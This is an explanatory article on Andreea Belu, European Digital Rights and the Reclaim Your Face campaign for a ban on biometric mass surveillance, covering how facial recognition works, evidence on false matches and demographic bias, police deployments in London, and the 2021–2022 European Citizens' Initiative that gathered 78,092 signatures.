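# Andreea Belu and the Reclaim Your Face campaign against biometric mass surveillance

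## Andreea Belu, European Digital Rights and the start of Reclaim Your Face

Reclaim Your Face is a campaign by European civil society groups for a legal ban on biometric mass surveillance, their term for the untargeted use of facial recognition and similar technology in places open to the public. Twelve organisations launched it in late 2020. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of digital rights groups, coordinated it, and Andreea Belu managed EDRi's campaigns and communications at the time. The coalition then collected signatures for a European Citizens' Initiative (ECI), an official EU petition that the European Commission must respond to if it gathers one million valid signatures and meets minimum numbers in at least seven member states. The coalition also lobbied over the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which lists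 prohibited practices in Article 5.

### EDRi and Belu's career

EDRi's members are independent organisations, most of them national, such as Bits of Freedom in the Netherlands and Homo Digitalis in Greece. They pursue their own priorities at home, while the Brussels office follows EU legislation and coordinates joint work. The network had 44 members in 2020. By the end of 2025, according to EDRi's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it had 47, plus 12 affiliates and 9 observers.

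Belu is Romanian and studied in Denmark. According to re:publica's 2019 speaker biography, *Andreea Belu*, she holds a master's degree in business administration and philosophy from Copenhagen Business School and writes about business practices. She co-founded a Danish NGO called OptIn4Privacy and chaired its board. She also worked for a start-up that made privacy-enhancing technology and for DataEthics.eu, a Danish think tank on data ethics. By 2019 she was EDRi's Campaigns and Communications Manager, responsible for building the network's capacity to campaign.

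She later became head of the team, and EDRi's *Our Team* page still listed her as Head of Campaigns and Communications in July 2026, responsible for the strategy behind the network's public campaigns and its policy communications. Executive Director Claire Fernandez left in June 2025, and her successor, Amber Sinha, started in December. In between, Belu led EDRi with Head of Policy Ella Jakubowska and Vanessa Buvens, who heads membership and community work.

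Belu's more recent research, as a 2024 fellow of the Green Web Foundation, was on the "twin transition", the EU's name for its joint green and digital policy. She scanned more than 400 articles, op-eds and press releases and consulted eleven people in EU politics, civil society and academia. Belu's *Twin transition* concludes that the pandemic, Russia's attack on Ukraine and the trade war between the United States and China shifted the narrative towards defence. Politicians had first presented digital technology as a means to green goals, but from 2022 they increasingly tied both to "strategic autonomy" and "economic security".

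### How facial recognition works

Biometric data are measurements of a person's body or behaviour, such as face, voice or gait, that software can use to recognise that person. A facial recognition system finds the face in a camera image and converts it into a template, a list of numbers that represents its features. It then compares the template with one or more stored templates and scores how similar they are. If a score passes a threshold chosen in advance, the system reports a match.

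The threshold matters because two photographs of the same person never produce exactly the same numbers, so the system can only estimate how alike two faces are. A low threshold lets it recognise people in poor light or at an odd angle, but also produces more matches between strangers. Raising the threshold reduces these false matches, but the system then fails to recognise more of the people it should.

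EDRi's *Remote biometric identification* (2023), a guide for lawmakers, separates verification from identification. Verification checks one person against one claimed identity, as when a phone compares its user's face with the template stored on the device, or a passport gate compares a traveller's face with the data on the passport's chip. Identification searches for a person among many records, as when police compare a passer-by with a watchlist. The person does not have to claim an identity or take any action.

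Identification also multiplies the chances of error. Suppose a system wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. A single comparison at a passport gate will almost never produce a false match. But if 100,000 people walk past a camera linked to a watchlist of 1,000, the system makes 100 million comparisons and should produce about 100 false matches, or twice as many if the watchlist doubles in size.

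Remote biometric identification (RBI) means identifying people at a distance, usually without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a database. EDRi proposed calling identification remote when the system can scan more than one person and those people may not know they are being scanned. It found no particular distance that would define the term. A traveller who enrols at home and then shows her face at an airport kiosk is identified, but not remotely. If the airport uses ceiling cameras to flag anyone who has not enrolled, the identification is remote because the cameras scan everybody. EDRi preferred to call RBI many-to-many matching because the camera has to process every face in view, even when the police are looking for one person.

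It is not always so easy to tell whether a system is remote. The European Commission says that a camera checking for banned individuals at a stadium entrance, as part of direct access control, is not remote because spectators actively step in front of it. Under EDRi's test, the answer would depend on whether the camera could also scan people who had not presented themselves.

RBI comes in two forms. Real-time RBI identifies people as a camera films them. Retrospective RBI, which EU texts often call "post" RBI, searches recorded material, most often CCTV footage, perhaps months later. Both forms use the same matching process.

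Other software draws conclusions from a face or body without necessarily identifying anyone. Biometric categorisation infers traits such as gender, and emotion recognition infers feelings. Examples in *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, include a social media platform that sorts users by sexual orientation assumed from their photos to target advertising, and a call centre that tracks its employees' anger through webcams and voice recognition.

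Biometric mass surveillance is the campaign's own term, and it cuts across these categories. It means indiscriminate or arbitrarily targeted processing of biometric data in publicly accessible spaces. EDRi's *Biometric Mass Surveillance* (2020) adds that the processing is large-scale and happens without the control or knowledge of passers-by. The term applies whether the operator is a police force or a shop, and whether or not the system discards the data afterwards. EDRi's examples include a 2019 trial at Brussels airport, in which Belgian police compared all visitors with a watchlist. Another is a system in the Italian city of Como that monitored public spaces for "loitering", including a green area where stranded migrants had stayed.

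The airport case shows where EDRi's definition of mass surveillance is open to dispute. EDRi took the definition from the Council of Europe, which counts any monitoring that does not target a specific individual. A police force with a watchlist could reply that it is looking for specific individuals. EDRi answers that everyone else is scanned too, without prior suspicion, so the search is untargeted however short the list. Much of the later argument over the law depends on which description one accepts.

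### From a paper to a campaign

EDRi set out its position before the campaign began. Jakubowska and Naranjo published *Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance* (2020) on 13 May 2020, while the Commission was consulting the public on its White Paper on Artificial Intelligence, an early step towards the AI Act. Jakubowska was the lead author, Diego Naranjo was then EDRi's head of policy, and 28 organisations took part in the consultation on the text. Jakubowska and Naranjo counted at least 15 European countries, not all in the EU, that had experimented with biometric mass surveillance technology in public spaces.

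Jakubowska and Naranjo made six demands. Member states should halt all biometric processing that could amount to mass surveillance in public spaces, disclose what they were already doing or planning, and drop any legislation that would establish more of it. The Commission should stop funding such projects, review existing EU laws on biometrics, and bring about an "immediate and indefinite ban" on biometric mass surveillance, if necessary by taking member states to court. They left room for targeted identity checks under clear and proportionate laws, and asked for strict controls rather than a ban on uses that did not contribute to mass surveillance.

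Reclaim Your Face turned this position into a public campaign. EDRi's *Annual Report* (2021) dates the launch to October 2020, but EDRi's *10,000 people demand a ban on biometric mass surveillance* (2020), posted two weeks after the event, gives 12 November. The November date is the better one for the public launch, since *#ReclaimYourFace* (2020), a notice by the American privacy group EPIC, reported it on 13 November as news of that month. A likely explanation is that the twelve organisations formed their coalition in October, as EDRi's *Reclaim Your Face impact in 2021* (2021) reports, and went public a few weeks later.

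According to Digital Watch's *European NGOs launch ‘Reclaim Your Face’ campaign against facial recognition*, the campaign opened by calling for authorities and companies to reveal where they use facial recognition and why (transparency), for biometric mass surveillance to be made illegal (red lines), and for people to keep their free will and freedom to choose (respect for humans). An informal online petition making these demands drew more than 10,000 signatures in its first two weeks. The European Commission had said that all legislative options were still open, but Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner in charge of digital policy, had recently said that she saw no need for further rules on biometrics.

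### Local cases and an EU demand

The organisers planned two phases. In the first, national groups would investigate and challenge particular systems in their own countries. In the second, the campaign would combine that work into a single demand on the EU, made through a European Citizens' Initiative (ECI). A city council can switch off its cameras without waiting for the EU to act, and a documented local case gives lobbyists a real example, rather than a hypothetical danger, to present to the Commission.

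Methods varied considerably between countries, as EDRi's *Campaign “Reclaim Your Face” calls for a Ban on Biometric Mass Surveillance* (2020) shows. In Italy, the Hermes Center worked with Wired Italy to investigate Como's cameras and used freedom of information requests to obtain documents on the role of the Chinese technology company Huawei. In Greece, Homo Digitalis used legal procedures. In March 2020 it asked the Greek data protection authority for an opinion on a police contract for devices that could recognise faces and fingerprints during street stops, and in June it filed two complaints about a central police database of passport holders' fingerprints.

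In Serbia, after freedom of information requests failed, SHARE Foundation asked Belgrade residents to photograph the cameras in their neighbourhoods and post the locations. In the Netherlands, Bits of Freedom used Amazon's publicly available Rekognition software and a public livestream to show how easily anyone could make a tool for stalking. The Czech group Iuridicum Remedium was mapping the country's biometric systems for a legal study it planned to present in parliament.

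Several of these actions began before the campaign. Homo Digitalis, for example, had filed its papers months before the launch. Reclaim Your Face contributed by giving existing national work a common name and a shared demand, but the campaign's early list of successes is a poor measure of what the coalition itself achieved.

### Who joined and why

The twelve groups that founded Reclaim Your Face all worked on digital rights or civil liberties. The campaign named them in its launch statement: the Hermes Center, Homo Digitalis, Bits of Freedom, Iuridicum Remedium, SHARE Foundation, Access Now, EDRi, Privacy International, ARTICLE 19, Germany's Chaos Computer Club, Poland's Panoptykon Foundation and France's La Quadrature du Net.

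The coalition grew quickly, though counts of its size differ. On 8 January 2021 EDRi gave the number as 22 groups, in a statement published by EUbusiness as *EDRi network launches public initiative against biometric mass surveillance* (2021). By 27 January there were over 30, more than half of them from outside EDRi's network, according to EDRi's *ReclaimYourFace activates the public and civil society to ban biometric mass surveillance* (2021). EDRi's annual report gives a figure of over 40 by the end of 2020, which is inconsistent with both counts unless it used a looser definition of membership. A later, undated list on the Reclaim Your Face website names 22 organisations that led the campaign and 54 partners, 76 in total. Political supporters, including the German and Czech Pirate parties and four members of the European Parliament, are listed separately.

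The partners included Football Supporters Europe, the trade union federation UNI-Europa, the LGBTQ+ group All Out, the Spanish Roma organisation Fundación Secretariado Gitano and groups for the rights of Sinti people. EDRi said in January 2021 that marginalised and racialised communities already bore the heaviest burden of surveillance, and that people usually sidelined in political debates should be at the forefront. The organisers also wanted to learn from them how surveillance feels. EDRi said this took time and had become a substantial part of the work. Through a parallel "Digital Dignity" coalition, it brought together activists from almost 20 human rights and social justice organisations.

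The coalition also had a practical purpose, because a million signatures was far more than the digital rights movement could expect from its own followers. EDRi said the coalition's growth made it confident of reaching the target.

The explanation about marginalised communities fits Roma and LGBTQ+ groups best. Police may disproportionately surveil racialised people, and a camera outside a gay bar can expose those who go in. Trade unions had a different stake, since employees can rarely refuse an employer's biometric system freely. Football supporters are not an obvious minority, but they gather in stadiums, which EDRi counted as publicly accessible spaces, and organisers of sports events were increasingly using facial recognition to admit people.

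### The division of work at EDRi

Belu and Jakubowska both worked on the campaign from the Brussels office. In September 2021, EDRi's *Our Team* page described Jakubowska as leading its advocacy on biometric mass surveillance and Belu as responsible for developing the network's campaign infrastructure. In August that year, the online magazine shado said in an author's note that Belu was managing EDRi's public mobilisation.

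"Infrastructure" here covers the less visible side of campaigning. During 2020 EDRi adopted rules for how its members would make joint decisions in EU-wide campaigns. It also held eight workshops, with 78 participants in total, and applied their lessons to the biometrics campaign. Belu managed this area, though the EDRi report does not credit the rules or the workshops to any one person. By September 2021 others were working in this area too, with campaigns officer Maria Belén Luna Sanz helping to build coalitions and an intern supporting the coordination and evaluation of the biometrics campaign.

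Jakubowska was the more public voice on policy. EDRi quoted her alongside Naranjo in its statement releasing the 2020 paper, which EUbusiness ran as *Civil society calls for a ban on biometric mass surveillance in Europe* (2020). It quoted her alone on the ECI in January 2021. Her title then was Policy and Campaigns Officer, so the two jobs were not strictly separate. She also presented the campaign at the Chaos Computer Club's online congress in 2021, in *Reclaim Your Face!*

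Belu's name appears on fewer texts. She wrote an article for shado in August 2021, and EDRi credited her as a contributor to its December 2021 review of the campaign's first full year. Her name is not in the credits of the 2020 paper. EDRi does not say in its accounts of the launch who chose the campaign's demands or decided to use an ECI.

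## The arguments for banning biometric mass surveillance

Belu argued publicly for a ban in *The dangers of Biometric Mass Surveillance #ReclaimYourFace*, an article she wrote for shado in August 2021. In this short polemic, she covers several technologies and asks readers to sign the ECI.

### Belu's argument

Belu first argues that biometric systems reduce people to measurements, such as the shape of a face or a way of walking, that capture only a small part of their identity. Whoever holds the data can then use it to target people, stereotype them or predict what they will do.

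Governments have repeatedly classified people's bodies to oppress them. Belu's examples include racial rule in South Africa and the Nazis' measurement of noses and heads. She argues that software which infers feelings, intentions, gender or dangerousness from a face revives the pseudosciences of phrenology and physiognomy. Phrenologists claimed to read character from the skull, and physiognomists from outward appearance generally. Companies and governments call the software's results objective, which in her view hides the discrimination and spares them responsibility for it. Because the cameras are in streets and stations, they also discourage people from protesting, including against the discrimination.

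The comparison with physiognomy is a good argument against emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, but it doesn't apply to identification, because matching a face to a watchlist involves no judgement about character. A police officer could accept everything Belu says about phrenology and still want a camera that finds a man wanted for rape. Her case against that camera has to rest on discrimination and the effects of watching public places.

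The article also doesn't distinguish between three complaints that need different remedies: the systems make mistakes, they make more mistakes about some groups than others, and they do harm even when they are accurate. Software that misgenders a trans woman harms her through an error, but software can also harm a dissident by correctly identifying him at a rally.

### The evidence behind her examples

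Belu writes that studies have proved that facial recognition software rates Black people's faces as angrier and more menacing than white people's. She names no study, but the likely source is Lauren Rhue's *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018). Rhue ran 400 photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial emotion-recognition programs. Face++ scored Black players as angrier than white players even when they smiled equally. Microsoft's program scored Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, though the gap disappeared as smiles widened. This is good evidence of bias in two emotion-recognition products, but Rhue did not test them on identifying people.

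Belu adds that several people of colour had been wrongfully arrested "due to this". The arrests were real, but they resulted from mistaken face matches, not from software measuring how angry people looked. In January 2020, for example, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, because software had wrongly matched his photograph to a shoplifter on CCTV.

Wrongful arrests have continued since. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) counts over a dozen in recent years. US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps, 50, at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025 while she was babysitting four children. She spent months in jail and is now suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). These cases show that the harm is serious but not how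 common it is, because nobody knows how many searches US police run or how many wrongful arrests go unreported.

Her remark about researchers who claim that a face can reveal sexual orientation fits a 2018 paper by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, who trained a classifier on 35,326 photographs from a US dating site. Given one gay and one heterosexual man, the classifier identified the gay man 81% of the time from one photograph of each, and 91% of the time from five. Human judges were right 61% of the time, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. Choosing between two men is also much easier than finding a minority in a crowd. When Wang and Kosinski simulated a group of 1,000 men, about 70 of them gay, only 47 of the 100 men the classifier ranked most likely to be gay were gay. Critics including the psychologist Alexander Todorov argued that the classifier had picked up grooming, glasses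 and camera angle rather than anything about the shape of the face.

Belu dismisses such work as phrenology but also calls the danger to queer people immense. Both can be true, because a government that persecutes gay people could act on an unreliable score, and a reliable one would let it find more of them. Wang and Kosinski themselves presented their result as a warning about privacy.

The record supports what Belu wrote about Moscow. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a prosecuted protester. Police found pictures of him on the messaging service Telegram and arrested him in the metro a week later. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the police had used facial recognition, since Russia offered no other explanation for how they had found him so quickly. It ruled that Russia had violated his rights to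 private life and free expression. Glukhin demonstrated alone, whereas Belu wrote about people at rallies, but the method was the same.

Her American example needs more qualification. The US Government Accountability Office reported in June 2021 that six federal agencies had used facial recognition on images from the unrest that followed the police killing of George Floyd. The agencies said they were looking for people suspected of crimes, which is a narrower use than targeting people for protesting.

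### Errors in a large crowd

A face recognition system with a low error rate can still produce mostly false alerts when very few of the people it scans are on the watchlist. Suppose 100,000 people walk past a police camera and 20 of them are wanted. The system recognises 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, an error rate of 0.1%. That gives about 100 false alerts and 18 true ones, so roughly 85% of alerts point to the wrong person.

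London's early deployments had a similar record. South West Londoner, a local news site, reports from deployment records that 87.5% of live facial recognition alerts from the Metropolitan Police (the Met) were false in 2020, compared with 0.56% in 2025. The Met now reports roughly one false alert for every 300,000 faces. At that rate, the crowd in the example would produce one false alert for every three such deployments.

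So better software largely removes the objection about mistakes, at least while police use it sparingly. If cameras scanned nine million Londoners once a day at the same low error rate, they would produce about 30 false alerts a day, or 11,000 a year. Greater accuracy also doesn't reduce the number of people scanned, so all 100,000 would still go through a police search. And a more reliable search is more useful to a government that wants a list of who attended a demonstration.

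### Errors across demographic groups

The most detailed recent evidence on unequal errors concerns retrospective searches. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software that British police use to search the Police National Database, which stores custody photographs from across the country. It used pictures of 401 volunteers, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets, and a database of about 180,000 custody images with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. When the volunteer's picture was in the database and the software required no minimum similarity score, the correct picture came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

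The laboratory also ran 3,914 searches for volunteers who were not in the database, so that any match would be false. At a threshold of 0.8, the software returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for White subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. At 0.9 there were no false matches, but the software found only 92% of the people in the database, and 87% of those who were Black.

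In this kind of search, a false match may make someone whose custody photograph is on file a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that a trained operator and an investigating officer must both check each match. It adds that the government has bought a replacement algorithm that can run at settings with no significant demographic variation.

The Met's live cameras use different software. The laboratory found it balanced by ethnicity and gender at the thresholds the force uses, which are at least 0.6 and typically 0.64, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. At 0.58 and 0.56, false matches rose and disproportionately affected Black people, as Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reported in 2023. In a newer test of another live system, Science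 & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports no statistically significant differences at the higher two of three thresholds.

A non-significant result does not prove equal treatment, because when false matches are very rare, a few hundred volunteers generate too few of them to reveal a moderate gap. In the Met's street deployments between September 2024 and September 2025, ten people set off false alerts, and eight of them were Black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Whether that is disproportionate depends on the racial mix of the people scanned. If 40% of them were Black and the software treated everyone alike, eight or more out of ten would happen by chance about once in 80 such years. That suggests unequal treatment, but ten cases are too few to settle the matter.

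### The case for authorised use

Supporters of regulated use argue that police already look for particular people in public, some of them dangerous and some missing, and that a camera does this better than an officer trying to remember hundreds of photographs. A complete ban would apply even when a vulnerable child has disappeared and the police know which station she is likely to pass through. Supporters can make this case without defending emotion recognition or scanning for its own sake.

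The Met's policy is an example of such regulation. Holgate and Farbey, the judges who reviewed it, set out its terms in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026). Police may use live facial recognition only at crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect major events or critical infrastructure, or where specific intelligence suggests that someone on the watchlist will appear. A senior officer must find each deployment proportionate. The software immediately deletes the template of anyone who does not match the watchlist, and that person's face appears blurred on the officers' screen. Police must delete the watchlist within 24 hours.

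On this view, an ordinary passer-by loses almost nothing. The Court of Appeal reached a similar conclusion in 2020 in *Bridges*, a case about police cameras in South Wales. It found the local policy too vague about whom police could put on a watchlist and where they could film, but it judged the effect on a passer-by who was not on the list to be negligible, and held that the number of people affected did not give that effect more weight.

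That reasoning is central to the dispute. If the harm is a tiny intrusion on each person, even the sum of those intrusions may never outweigh the capture of a rapist. Belu describes the harm differently, as a society "in which every single one of us is treated as a potential crime suspect". People in such a society lose the general expectation that they can go about in public without the police checking who they are. The public shares that expectation, so measuring the effect on one passer-by will miss the loss.

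POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, cites Home Office research from 2025 in which 64% of people supported police use of facial recognition and 11% opposed it. Some academics prefer regulating facial recognition to banning it. The ethicists Marcus Smith and Seumas Miller argued in a 2022 paper that the technology has great potential to solve crimes, and that the law should balance security against privacy, autonomy and democratic accountability.

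### What police results can show

The fullest recent figures come from the Metropolitan Police, which scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025. POST counts 2,077 alerts, 2,067 of them correct, and 962 arrests. More than a quarter of the arrests were for offences involving violence against women and girls, according to the Met's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). One man had been wanted by the courts for nearly ten years. The system wrongly flagged ten people. Officers did not stop four of them and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each.

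The force reports a false-alert rate of 0.0003%, which is the number of false alerts divided by the number of faces scanned. An officer deciding whether to trust an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are false, which is also low, at about 0.5%.

More than half of the correct alerts did not end in an arrest, partly because watchlists include people under court orders, whom officers may stop to check that they are complying. In one case, officers found a forbidden private browser on a registered sex offender's phone, and he went to prison. Big Brother Watch (2025), a British civil liberties group, objected that the cameras were not mainly finding serious wanted criminals.

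Arrest totals also can't show how many of the people arrested would have been found anyway, what the same officers would have achieved on other work, or how many wanted people the cameras missed. The Met's announcement of the results gives no figure for missing people found, although finding them is one of the most persuasive reasons for allowing the technology.

In Croydon, south London, the Metropolitan Police used live facial recognition cameras fixed to street furniture from October 2025 to March 2026. Officers made 173 arrests in 24 operations, and crime in the area was 10.5% lower than a year earlier, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. Showing that the cameras caused the drop, rather than other policing or a wider fall in crime, would require a comparison with similar areas that had no cameras.

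A trial by London's rail police went much worse than the Met's deployments. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the rail police spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. The difference suggests that results depend heavily on the location and the watchlist, and that the Met's arrest figures are a poor guide to what another force would get. The Met's cameras clearly find people on its lists and, at current settings, rarely flag the wrong person, but the evidence that they reduce crime is weak.

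Even one false alert can lead to more than a five-minute conversation. In February 2024, before the period the Met reported on, its cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to his brother. Officers doubted the match but questioned Thompson, made him prove his identity and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. The force later paid him a settlement.

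Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's revised policy in court and lost in April 2026. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the judges considered only whether the policy was clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. They did not consider the merits of facial recognition, and the claimants had not argued that the policy was disproportionate. The ruling was therefore narrower than Met Commissioner Mark Rowley suggested when he said it confirmed that the force was using the technology responsibly. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, notes that the case's narrow framing left significant questions unanswered.

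### Whether safeguards last

The campaign replies that such rules stop working once the cameras and databases exist. Reclaim Your Face's *The problem* predicts, for example, that if governments store fingerprints, they will use them for more and more purposes. The software, cameras and trained staff are expensive to put in place but cheap to reuse, so each new use looks like a small step.

Britain offers some evidence for this. The Police National Database is the clearest case because the safeguard there was simply a higher threshold. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that the higher threshold reduced bias, but forces had it reversed after complaining that it gave them fewer leads. The share of searches that produced possible matches had fallen from 56% to 14%.

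Outside oversight was also slow. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only about a week before it responded publicly. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier. In 2024 it emerged that police had run facial recognition searches on the passport database, which holds photographs that over 45 million people provided in order to travel.

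The use of facial recognition has also spread. The Met began trials of live facial recognition in 2016 with movable cameras. It plans to put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Big Brother Watch (2026) reported that in November 2026 the Met began a trial in which 100 officers scan faces with handheld devices. The Home Office has announced 40 more camera vans for forces across England and Wales, and its immigration enforcement arm expects to expand its use of the technology at ports.

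The Met's policy is also broader than talk of terrorists and missing children suggests. The offences that can put someone on a hotspot watchlist include theft, property damage and immigration offences. A crime hotspot is a small area whose crime rate, or rate of increase, is in the top quarter for its police district. Because this measure is relative, some areas will always qualify, however far crime falls.

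None of this proves that regulation must fail. The laboratory test that exposed the bias was a safeguard, and the government bought a new algorithm. After *Bridges*, the Met had to write rules that could survive a court challenge. In November 2026, a US federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for cheque fraud although he had not been at the bank. The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Osorio's complaint says that the police department's own policy already treated a match as only a lead. A detective allegedly ignored that policy, and a court may now enforce it, two years after the arrest.

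Someone who favours regulation will conclude that the rules need to be in statute, with an independent body to enforce them. Britain has no primary legislation specific to facial recognition, so its failures are weaker evidence of what a strict law could do. The campaign answers that a ban is easier to enforce, because an inspector who finds a camera scanning a crowd doesn't have to check which match threshold it uses or who is on the watchlist. That is a real advantage, but a ban would also mean that police don't find some wanted people, and the British record alone isn't enough to judge how much weight each deserves.

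### Evidence on deterring protest

The claim that surveillance deters protest matters most to the campaign's case, because it applies even to a perfectly accurate system. It is also the hardest to test, because researchers can count the people at a demonstration but not those who stayed at home, and attendance also depends on the cause, the weather and police behaviour.

In a survey for the London Policing Ethics Panel, published in 2019, more than a third of respondents aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where police used live facial recognition. People often do not do what they tell pollsters they will, so this is better evidence of unease than of lower attendance. In a 2016 study of actual behaviour, Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US online surveillance in June 2013.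 The study shows that people can change their lawful behaviour when they believe someone is watching, but reading an article alone is quite different from attending a public event.

The British courts have not settled the question. In the Thompson case, the High Court accepted that live facial recognition may engage the rights to free expression and assembly, particularly at protests. It relied on the Met's policy, which requires officers to consider the risk of a "chilling effect" before each deployment, and did not try to measure that effect. It gave little weight to much of Carlo's evidence because she had acted as an advocate rather than a witness of fact.

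Moscow is the strongest example, and Glukhin's arrest would give any Russian protester good reason to stay at home. But Russia prosecutes peaceful demonstrators, so the fear there comes from the punishment as much as from the camera. In a country where protest is legal and courts are independent, the deterrent effect is probably smaller, and nobody has measured it well. Part of the campaign's argument for such countries is that a later government would inherit the cameras and might use them with less restraint.

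## The European Citizens' Initiative, 2021–2022

Belu's job during the signature drive was to mobilise the public, which the campaign did mainly through the ECI. The organisers needed a million signatures and collected 78,092.

### How an ECI works

At least seven EU citizens, living in seven different member states, must put forward an initiative. Before registering the proposal, the Commission checks that it has the power to propose such a law and that the request is not abusive, frivolous or contrary to EU values. Registration therefore doesn't mean that the Commission agrees with the proposal. Under *Regulation (EU) 2019/788 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), the organisers choose a start date within six months of registration and normally have twelve months to collect signatures.

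Organisers must also reach a national minimum in at least seven member states. Each country's minimum is its number of seats in the European Parliament multiplied by the Parliament's total number of seats, which was 705 when the Commission registered this initiative. The minimum was 67,680 signatures for Germany, which had 96 seats, and 4,230 for Malta, which had six. Only EU citizens can sign, and their signatures count towards their country of nationality.

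National authorities verify the signatures, so signatories had to give more than a name and an email address. Reclaim Your Face's *Why a European Citizens' Initiative?* lists the requirements by country. Citizens of nine countries, including Germany and France, had to give their full address and date of birth. Those of the other 18, including Italy, Spain and Poland, had to give a personal identification number or an identity document number.

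If an initiative succeeds, the Commission must meet the organisers within a month and the Parliament must give them a public hearing within three months. The Commission must publish its conclusions within six months and explain what action it will take, if any, and why. EDRi's *Who, What, Why?*, a guide for potential signatories, described a successful ECI as "legally binding on the European Commission", but the Commission is only obliged to respond and does not have to propose a law.

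### What the organisers asked for

The organisers applied to register the initiative on 15 October 2020, four weeks before the campaign's public launch. Their official representatives were Diego Naranjo of EDRi and Riccardo Coluccini, an Italian campaigner. The European Commission replied that it could not register the whole text, because a European Citizens' Initiative can only request a proposal for a legal act and the organisers had also asked it to issue a recommendation, carry out research and start infringement procedures. The organisers sent an amended version in December, and the Commission registered it on 7 January 2021 in its *Commission Implementing Decision of 7.1.2021 on the request for registration* (2021).

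In the amended text, the organisers asked for a law to prohibit "indiscriminate or arbitrarily-targeted uses of biometrics which can lead to unlawful mass surveillance". The proposed ban covered public authorities and companies, and both trials and permanent systems. An annex extended it to profiling and to publicly accessible spaces online. The organisers also attached a draft law.

The initiative's wording ruled out systems "insofar as" they could interfere with fundamental rights unnecessarily or disproportionately, so a police force could argue that its own cameras were necessary and proportionate. The annex largely countered that argument by calling biometric identification in public spaces inherently disproportionate. The Commission left four accompanying measures out of the registration, including an end to its own funding of research into such technology.

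### The collection period and the result

Collection opened on 17 February 2021 and would normally have closed on 16 February 2022. Temporary pandemic rules, however, let the European Commission add three months at a time while restrictions in enough member states substantially hampered paper collection and publicity. Two days after the drive began, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/360* (2021) moved the deadline to 1 May 2022. In June, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/944* (2021) moved it to 1 August 2022. Seven member states had reported national lockdowns that April, and twelve had reported local ones.

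The final count in Reclaim Your Face's *How do we make a change?* was 7.8% of the required million signatures. The campaign gained about 147 signatures a day over nearly seventeen and a half months, but needed almost 1,900. Almost 30,000 signatures came from Germany, according to *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022), which Reclaim Your Face published on closing day. That was more than a third of the total but less than half of the German minimum.

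As a result, the Commission did not have to meet the organisers or answer them, and the Parliament did not have to hold a hearing. The organisers also could not submit the signatures for verification, so 78,092 is the number of forms received, and national authorities did not confirm the signatures. According to Reclaim Your Face's *Privacy Policy*, EDRi sent no data to the Commission and permanently deleted the forms.

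### Why so few people signed

In its closing statement, the campaign gave two reasons for falling short of a million signatures: it had worked during a pandemic, and it had refused to buy targeted advertising on social media, which it called "surveillance ads". Platforms target these ads by analysing data about their users, so the campaign would have been paying for the tracking it opposed. By the campaign's count, only six of the 90 ECIs started by then had reached a million signatures, and all six had used targeted advertising.

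The campaign relied on partners' newsletters, shared social media posts and street collection. Once the pandemic allowed, it trained more than 80 people from over seven countries to explain biometric surveillance, handle signatories' data safely and approach strangers. Volunteers collected paper signatures in Portugal, Italy, Germany, Czechia and Greece. Iuridicum Remedium also promoted the campaign at festivals and at screenings of its film *Digital Dissidents*.

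Refusing targeted advertising probably lost the campaign signatures, but we can't estimate how many from the six successful initiatives. The campaign published no evidence for its claim that those six used targeted advertising, and EDRi had said only that "most other ECIs" did in an earlier guide. Even if all six used it, unsuccessful initiatives may have used it too.

The organisers could not have afforded much advertising anyway. They declared about €46,800 in funding between October 2020 and August 2021, all but €2,000 of it from EDRi. If they had spent all of it on advertisements, they would have had less than five cents for each signature they needed.

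Stop Finning, a campaign against the trade in shark fins, and Save Bees and Farmers both passed a million signatures despite the pandemic. With pandemic extensions, they had about two years to collect, over six months longer than Reclaim Your Face. At its average rate, Reclaim Your Face would have gathered only about 29,000 more signatures in those extra months.

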